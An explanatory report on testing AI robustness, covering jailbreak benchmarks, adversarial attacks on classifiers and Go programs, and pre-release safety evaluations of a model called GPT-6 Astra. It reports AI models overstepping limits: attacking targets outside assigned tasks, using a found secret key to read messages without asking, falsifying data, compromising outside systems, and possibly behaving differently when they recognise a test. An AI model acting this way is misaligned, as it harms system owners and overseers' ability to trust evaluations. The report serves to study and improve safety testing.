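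Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. They may also have failed to understand a request written in code, or given a harmful answer in a form that the judge couldn't read. Only the first would count as resistance, and Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

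Testers could also put harmless requests into the same jailbreaks, to see whether the model rejects anything that looks like an attack. They could ask the model to decode the disguised text, to check whether it can interpret the request.

The benchmark's judge adds to the uncertainty. On 859 answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With these rates, the correction formula changes 11.08% to −59% and 18.65% to −42%, which is impossible. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe answers in the full run, it would have reported at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there than in the labelled sample.

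One likely reason is that the labelled answers were all responses to jailbreaks, which Maple and colleagues found harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If so, the judge may raise more false alarms when models are attacked, and some of the 7.57-point gap may be judge error. MLCommons grades each model against a reference model to cancel out shared errors, but Maple and colleagues accept that this doesn't remove errors that differ between models or between plain and attacked requests.

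### Counting refusals of harmless requests

*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. Like Scale's cyber tests, the index counts unnecessary refusals against a model. It averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on related subjects, giving more weight to the refusals of harmful requests.

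A combined score depends on how its parts are weighted. Suppose a simple weighted average counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 67 out of 100, which is high for a model that never helps anyone. One that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones would score 93. A buyer should therefore look at both rates as well as the combined score.

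The AI Security Leaderboard has no such check, because all 360 of its requests are harmful. Claude Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked every plain request before the model could answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of openly harmful requests blocked at that point ranged from none of the chemical ones to all of the biological ones. Blocking harmful requests early is good, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many legitimate chemists or security researchers the same safeguards would turn away, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in usefulness.

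Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any separate safety filters. This is reasonable, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But the index therefore compares complete products with models alone, so its ranking doesn't directly show how safe an open-weight model would be after a company adds its own filters.

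### Comparing different studies

Researchers often directly compare attack success rates from different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons make sense only if the studies aim to measure comparable quantities and their requests and judges measure those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how the first condition can fail with a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, the search method that adds a string of tokens to a request. For each request, the new method generated 392 answers and kept the most promising one, while GCG had a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The researchers liken comparing the two rates to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

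They also sent plain requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and succeeded on 83% of them. In a separate study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of a clever jailbreak's apparent power may come from having many tries. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to compare any new attack with plain repetition.

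The second condition can fail because of the requests. In the same study of 17 methods, the supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Answers to the other nine still raise the success rate, even though they don't clearly violate the policy.

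Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose comparing attacks by how much computing they require. If an attack succeeds on the first try against one model and on the tenth against another, its success rate at ten tries is 100% for both, even though the second model took more work to break. They plot how the share of requests on which an attack succeeds changes with the computing used, and report how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of them.

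One study tested ready-made jailbreak templates on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Within ten tries, the templates worked on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% to the largest. The models differed much more in how much computing it took to succeed on half the requests. The largest model required nearly three times as much as the smallest with the templates, and 20 times as much with GCG, another attack method.

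Computing is a fairer unit than tries when one attack makes a single query per try and another makes hundreds of calculations. But it also reflects a model's size, not just its resistance. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of GCG takes roughly 14 times as much computing, regardless of safety training. Someone attacking a closed model pays the company's prices and may spend more on skilled labour than on queries or computing. FAR.AI's dollar figures are closer to what that attacker would pay, but they change whenever a company changes its prices.

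Chouldechova and colleagues are right that most comparisons between papers don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A difference of a few points between two papers could easily come from their methods. Success rates are still useful within one study, where testers can give every model the same requests and number of tries, and check the judge's accuracy on each model. A gap of 63 universal jailbreaks to none is then hard to explain by judge error, especially as FAR.AI's judge misses real jailbreaks much more often than it flags false ones.

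Researchers can sometimes repair a comparison between two studies if both saved every answer. They can have one judge score all the answers, then recalculate the success rates for the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because the saved data weren't detailed enough.

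## How is robustness tested in systems that classify and predict?

Testers can check the output of a system that labels photographs or predicts loan repayments against a known answer, so they avoid the judging errors that affect jailbreak studies. But researchers overestimated the robustness of image classifiers for years because their attacks were too weak.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

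An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Tests with adversarial examples therefore limit the change. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the most common rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Computers usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. A common limit on the change to each value is 8/255, or eight steps up or down, which people barely notice. Another limit applies to the total distance between the original and altered pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

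*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced an attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The loss, L, measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Its gradient, ∇L, shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the answer worse. The attack moves every value by the full ε in the direction that makes the answer worse, however small the effect.

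These tiny changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of a picture's colour values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and an attacker can alter each one slightly so that every change moves the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. The paper's hypothesis is that neural networks behave enough like such sums to share the weakness. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

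The gradient is accurate only close to the current picture, so one big step can overshoot. The repeated form of the attack takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here "clip" keeps each value within ε of the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step attack was designed to be fast and that the repeated form gives better results. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a version that starts from a random point within the limit, became the usual test.

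### Defences that hid the gradient

All of these attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can beat them by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some included a step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so each calculation gave a different gradient, or used such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

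If a defence cleaned up the picture before classifying it, the researchers ran the clean-up as normal but calculated the gradient as if the clean-up had changed nothing. If a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, which were tested without any extra protection.

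Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, still gave some protection against attacks. The best-known version correctly classified 47% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is faulty, such as one-step attacks outperforming repeated ones, or an attack with no limit on the change sometimes failing. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences hide their gradients without showing any of them.

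By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but defences were still being broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to get around all 13 defences they studied. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. That conclusion may not hold for long. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 real defences, and the best agent beat 21% of them. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so they could probably beat well over 21% now.

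### The standard suite and its leaderboard

Defences were hard to compare when adaptive attacks depended on the skill of whoever designed them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and it cut the accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

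In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a public leaderboard based on the AutoAttack suite. They generally exclude defences that use randomness, lack useful gradients or run an optimisation loop, so that results from a standard attack are more trustworthy. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, because the leaderboard is meant to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

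A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows why those exclusions matter. It combines predictions from noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, and it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 11% on a sample of 100 images. They made a copy of the model without the step that hid the gradient, attacked the copy, and used the resulting images on the original.

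They also tested whether the attack from the original evaluation could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They retrained the last layer of the model so that every picture was sure to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time. The first version of their own attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, and it needed correcting after one of the defence's inventors found the bug.

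On CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit, the leading model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones. A model with no defence scores 94.78% and 0%. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different model first, with 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues rank that model second, with 73.10%. The lower figure probably comes from an attack tailored to the model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 62.12% of attacked images correctly, with the limit on the attack half as large.

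Perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 may be the wrong target. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who built the leading model, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robustness would level off near 90% as models and training data grow. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some images no longer matched their labels. Matching human performance by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

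Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models are, on average, 8.52 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models with the same architecture. A company that expects few attackers may reasonably decide against adversarial training, because its model would be less accurate even when nobody attacks it.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input.

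The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy, and give the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. The answer then can't change if the total distance between the original and altered pictures is less than

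R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

In the proof, the worst possible classifier with this p separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away. An attacker who moves the picture less than that leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, so the vote doesn't change. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

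A radius of 0.64 is small. It would allow an attacker to change 1,000 colour values by about five steps out of 255 each. The ImageNet attacks on the leaderboard may change every colour value by four steps, which in a standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels adds up to a distance of about 6.1. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right and can also certify, falls quickly as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

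| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods improve on these figures, for example by using a second model to remove the noise before classification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing still scales better to large models and datasets than exact methods do.

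A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. The certificate also covers only the kind of change considered in the proof. If black tape on a road sign turned 1,000 white pixels black in a picture, 3,000 colour values would change by the full range. That would move the picture a distance of about 55, far outside any radius in the table. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take both pictures and text, but its certificates cover only changes to the pictures, so an attacker could still change the words.

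The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Testers estimate a lower bound on p from a sample of noisy copies, and a small sample limits the radius they can prove. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a system that looks for attacks in network traffic, with σ = 0.25 and 200 samples. Even if all 200 receive the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of only about 0.985 at 95% confidence, which limits the provable radius to about 0.54.

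In that study, measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy. Some of the gap comes from the cautious bound, and some arises because measured robustness leaves out cases that the system got wrong before any attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The researchers also designed their attacks on a different model, and attacks designed for the system itself might have narrowed the gap.

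Another approach guarantees robustness without sampling. If a network's score can't change by more than K for each unit of change in the input, and the score is m away from the point where the answer flips, then no input change smaller than m ÷ K can flip the answer. Developers have to build the network so that K is small and easy to calculate, which used to restrict them to small models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the method to models with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points over earlier models of this kind.

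### Superhuman players with amateur mistakes

In the board game Go, an attacker can make any legal move, so robustness tests don't limit it to small changes. They check whether it can reliably make a strong program lose. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

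The attacker isn't a better Go player than KataGo, since its strategy is poor against anyone who notices the threat. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily teach a novice to defend against it. They tested three attempted fixes by training new attackers against each one. These attackers could query the program but couldn't see its weights.

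KataGo's developer had tried the first repair, adding positions from the ring attack to its training games. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing as the defence, it won 92% of games with only a slightly different version of the ring. A second attacker won 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

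They then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that learns mostly from games against itself rarely meets an opponent who plays strangely.

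More search helped KataGo, but the strongest attack on a May 2024 version still won 56% of games when the program searched very deeply. That is a very poor result for a program that should almost never lose. Games against ordinary opponents could not have revealed the problem, because good players had no reason to try such an odd strategy.

### Change without an opponent

Robustness to attack may not help a system handle conditions that no attacker caused, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, so a single average would have hidden the low accuracy in fog.

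Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they divided a model's errors on each type by those of an older model, AlexNet, before averaging. But a developer who knows the 15 types can train for them. A newer set adds corruptions based on the three-dimensional layout of a scene, such as fog that thickens with distance, partly to check whether models have become too specialised in the original 15.

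Artificial changes to images, such as added snow, may not match the conditions of real use. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets published in 2021 by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, uses differences that already existed, such as those between hospitals, regions and years. One task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. A model was about 93% accurate on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but about 70% accurate on images from another hospital. A hospital that bought the model based on the first figure would get more than four times as many errors as it expected.

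Models trained the same way can differ in robustness even when they score almost the same on standard tests. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the accuracy target allow many different solutions. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out images but differed much more on some corrupted images, such as pixelated ones.

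D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical systems. Models that graded eye disease equally well on familiar images differed in accuracy on images from a camera type they hadn't been trained on. Other models predicted kidney injury from hospital records equally well, but relied to different degrees on when staff had ordered tests, which can vary between hospitals.

A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score may therefore be choosing almost at random between a model that works with a new camera and one that doesn't. A retrained model can also be less robust than the previous version, even if the data and code stay the same.

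### Building a stress test

A stress test measures performance under a condition that is likely to occur in use. Testers can start by listing who is expected to use the system, where, and with what equipment, and then identify how these conditions differ from the training data. They then need test data, preferably real, for each difference.

| System | Condition in use | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
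| X-ray reader | A hospital with different scanners | Keep whole hospitals out of the training data, not just random patients |
| Kidney-injury predictor | Staff order blood tests at other times | Change the recorded times but leave the medical measurements alone |
| Credit scorer | A recession | Train on earlier loans and test on loans from a downturn |
| Road-sign camera | Snow | Photograph snow-covered signs, and use artificial snow for rarer cases |

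Testers should decide what result would be acceptable in each condition before they see the scores. They should report the worst condition as well as the average, and test several retrained copies of the model to find out how much the scores vary by chance. Separate tests are needed to compare results for different groups of people. Some conditions will appear only in live use.

Credit scoring is harder to test than image recognition. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its records contain no outcomes for the people it refused. If it plans to lend more freely, it has little data on the applicants it would newly accept. The lender could collect that data in a small trial by approving some borderline applicants at random, though some of them would default.

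Applicants may also try to improve their scores, and a limit of 8/255 doesn't describe what they can do. They can easily change the stated purpose of a loan or pay off a card the week before applying, but they can't change their repayment history. A sensible threat model lists which entries an applicant can alter, by how much, and how much money or effort each change takes. Testers can then search for the easiest set of changes that turns a refusal into an approval. If the easiest way is to pay off real debt, the model may be working as intended, but if choosing "home improvement" from a menu is enough, applicants can get approved without being any more likely to repay.

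## What can an evaluation before release establish?

Developers test a system before release because it is easier to change their plans then. If the results are bad, they can retrain the model, add safeguards, limit who may use it, or delay the release. After release, the same fault may already have harmed someone, and developers who have published the model's weights can't take them back.

Developers of leading models report much of this testing in a system card, a document published with each new model. Capability tests measure how much the model could help someone with bad intentions if it had no safeguards. Safeguard tests measure whether people can get that help from the finished product. Alignment tests check for harmful behaviour that no user asked for, such as lying about the work it has done or getting around a restriction. Outside organisations usually run some tests too.

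### How thresholds turn results into decisions

A score does little to guide decisions unless the developer has said beforehand which scores would change its plans. Many developers now do this in published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared 12 of them. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven covered elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities. This is worrying because a model whose capabilities are underestimated may never appear to reach a threshold.

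Some of this is now compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds. The European Commission's code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI doesn't release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" those risks. "Critical" covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

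A model that reaches a threshold can still be released. OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High for both cybersecurity and biology, and added safeguards (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is largely a matter of judgement.

The thresholds also need interpreting. In biology, the High threshold means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI can't easily test that directly, so it uses exams on laboratory work and compares the model with experts. A model may outscore most experts on an exam and still be a poor guide for a novice in the laboratory.

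A developer can also judge a model by comparing it with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release and which the company had rated a very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A rewrite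 can tighten or loosen the rules, but a threshold is a weaker commitment if the company can change it when a model reaches it.

### A worked case: GPT-6 Astra

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much a capability result can depend on elicitation. Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, refuses some questions about dangerous biology because of its training, and on an exam a refusal looks the same as not knowing the answer. OpenAI therefore reported each score twice, the second time counting refusals as correct.

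| Biology test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and treated Astra as High. The result on the hands-on test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra declined to answer about 27% of the questions fully, so it fails if those count as wrong and passes if they count as right. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would score about 86% here and still pass, though the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

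For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusal training. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect it, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version doesn't always score highest, so it makes sense to test both. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests, but OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

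Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

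OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, and weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved far more of its challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because the tests used different targets or allowed different amounts of effort. OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI could have argued that two targets aren't many, but it chose the more cautious reading.

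That was sensible, because OpenAI says its capability results are a lower bound, and better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal greater capability.

Outside testers covered safeguards and alignment as well as capability. All of these results come from OpenAI's system card.

| Tester | What it measured | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking challenges solved | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
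| SecureBio | Harmful biology requests refused | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| SecureBio | Harmless biology requests allowed | 95.3% | 99% |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injections that worked within 15 tries | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Apollo Research | Runs in which the model falsified data | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| UK AISI | Simulated runs with attacks outside the assigned task | 60 of 499 | Not reported |

Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them. One measured part of these searches used about 200,000 chip-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip.

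The alignment tests are a good reason to use more than one tester. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. UK AISI used a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 runs in 500. Astra's result in OpenAI's test was a real improvement, but it didn't carry over to a somewhat different situation.

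The tests changed how OpenAI handled Astra. The Critical rating meant that the model needed safeguards inside the company too, so OpenAI encrypted saved copies of it, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. According to Constantin, the extra monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

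Testing also created risks. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and elsewhere affected outside systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one case in which they compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, so not every delay to Astra came from its test results. The schedule was still tight. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, still called the evidence that the model might be Critical "preliminary".

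### From a sample to millions of requests

A test before release covers a tiny share of the requests a popular model will receive. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

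Jones and colleagues offer a way to need fewer in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They don't just count failures. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is minute. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the rise will often follow a pattern:

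−log Q(n) ≈ A × n^(−b)

Q(n) is roughly the probability of failure for the riskiest of n requests. Testers fit A and b to the requests they have tried, then use the formula to estimate Q(n) for larger n.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5. If it keeps shrinking by the same factor (5/6) with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 2.9 at a million requests, and the riskiest of those will have about a 1-in-800 chance. Sending each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have produced no dangerous instructions.

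Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They warn that a small test set may miss the extreme part of the distribution. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. That assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst request or when a new group of users has unusual needs.

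*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes the idea further, with a cheaper way to estimate each request's risk. If F is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some limit, then

chance that at least one of n requests exceeds the limit = 1 − Fⁿ

The researchers took 309 harmful requests, each written in 25 ways, and randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 versions for evaluation. The other 70% stood in for deployment. They conclude that estimates from the first group can model the risk in the second. This was an easy test because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and a random split would put different wordings of nearly every request in both groups. In a real deployment, users will also make requests that the evaluation didn't include in any wording.

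### Replaying real work

Developers can test a model in conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools, so neither Astra nor Sol could damage anything. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour by severity.

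Astra received 34 flags at the second-highest level, which includes deleting data without approval and switching off monitoring, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and keys, even though it had fewer flags overall.

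The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Astra's own rate of 0.063% is less certain, because sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%, and the monitor may make mistakes. OpenAI treats the replay mainly as a comparison between models and as a guide to risk inside the company, because its engineers don't use models the way the public does. Within those limits, the replay is better evidence than a set of invented tasks.

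### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They usually measure it by having another model read the reasoning that the tested model writes before answering, and counting how often that reasoning mentions a test. This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words, so the true rate may be higher.

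Apollo found such reasoning in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rate was much lower in OpenAI's replayed tasks, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which were real work by a mixture of models, it was 0.76%. Models therefore sometimes mistake real work for a test, and some of their apparent awareness during tests may only reflect a general tendency to raise the possibility of a test.

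A model's awareness that it may be in a test can distort results in either direction. It may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. This complicates UK AISI's 12% result, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. UK AISI was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case. It also notes that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of an environment simulated before taking real actions outside their task, so a model's suspicion doesn't reliably excuse its behavior.

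Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time Apollo had. That seems right for Apollo's tests, but applying it to every test would be too pessimistic. Awareness of testing is less of a problem for capability results, since a model that breaks into a browser has shown that it can, whatever it believes the test is for.

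Evaluators can check whether a result holds after removing the cases in which a model voiced awareness of being tested. When OpenAI dropped every replayed task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the original 53%. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still could.

Another response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI asked a model to pick the real conversation from a pair, one original and one replayed with Astra. The judge wrongly picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate in the replay as in live use. Matching rates of misbehaviour would be even more convincing, but a developer can only check those once people are using the model.

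### Short windows and changing versions

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. The usual minimum under the European Commission's code is 20 business days. UK AISI also described part of its testing time as limited and couldn't complete some of its planned tests of Astra as an agent.

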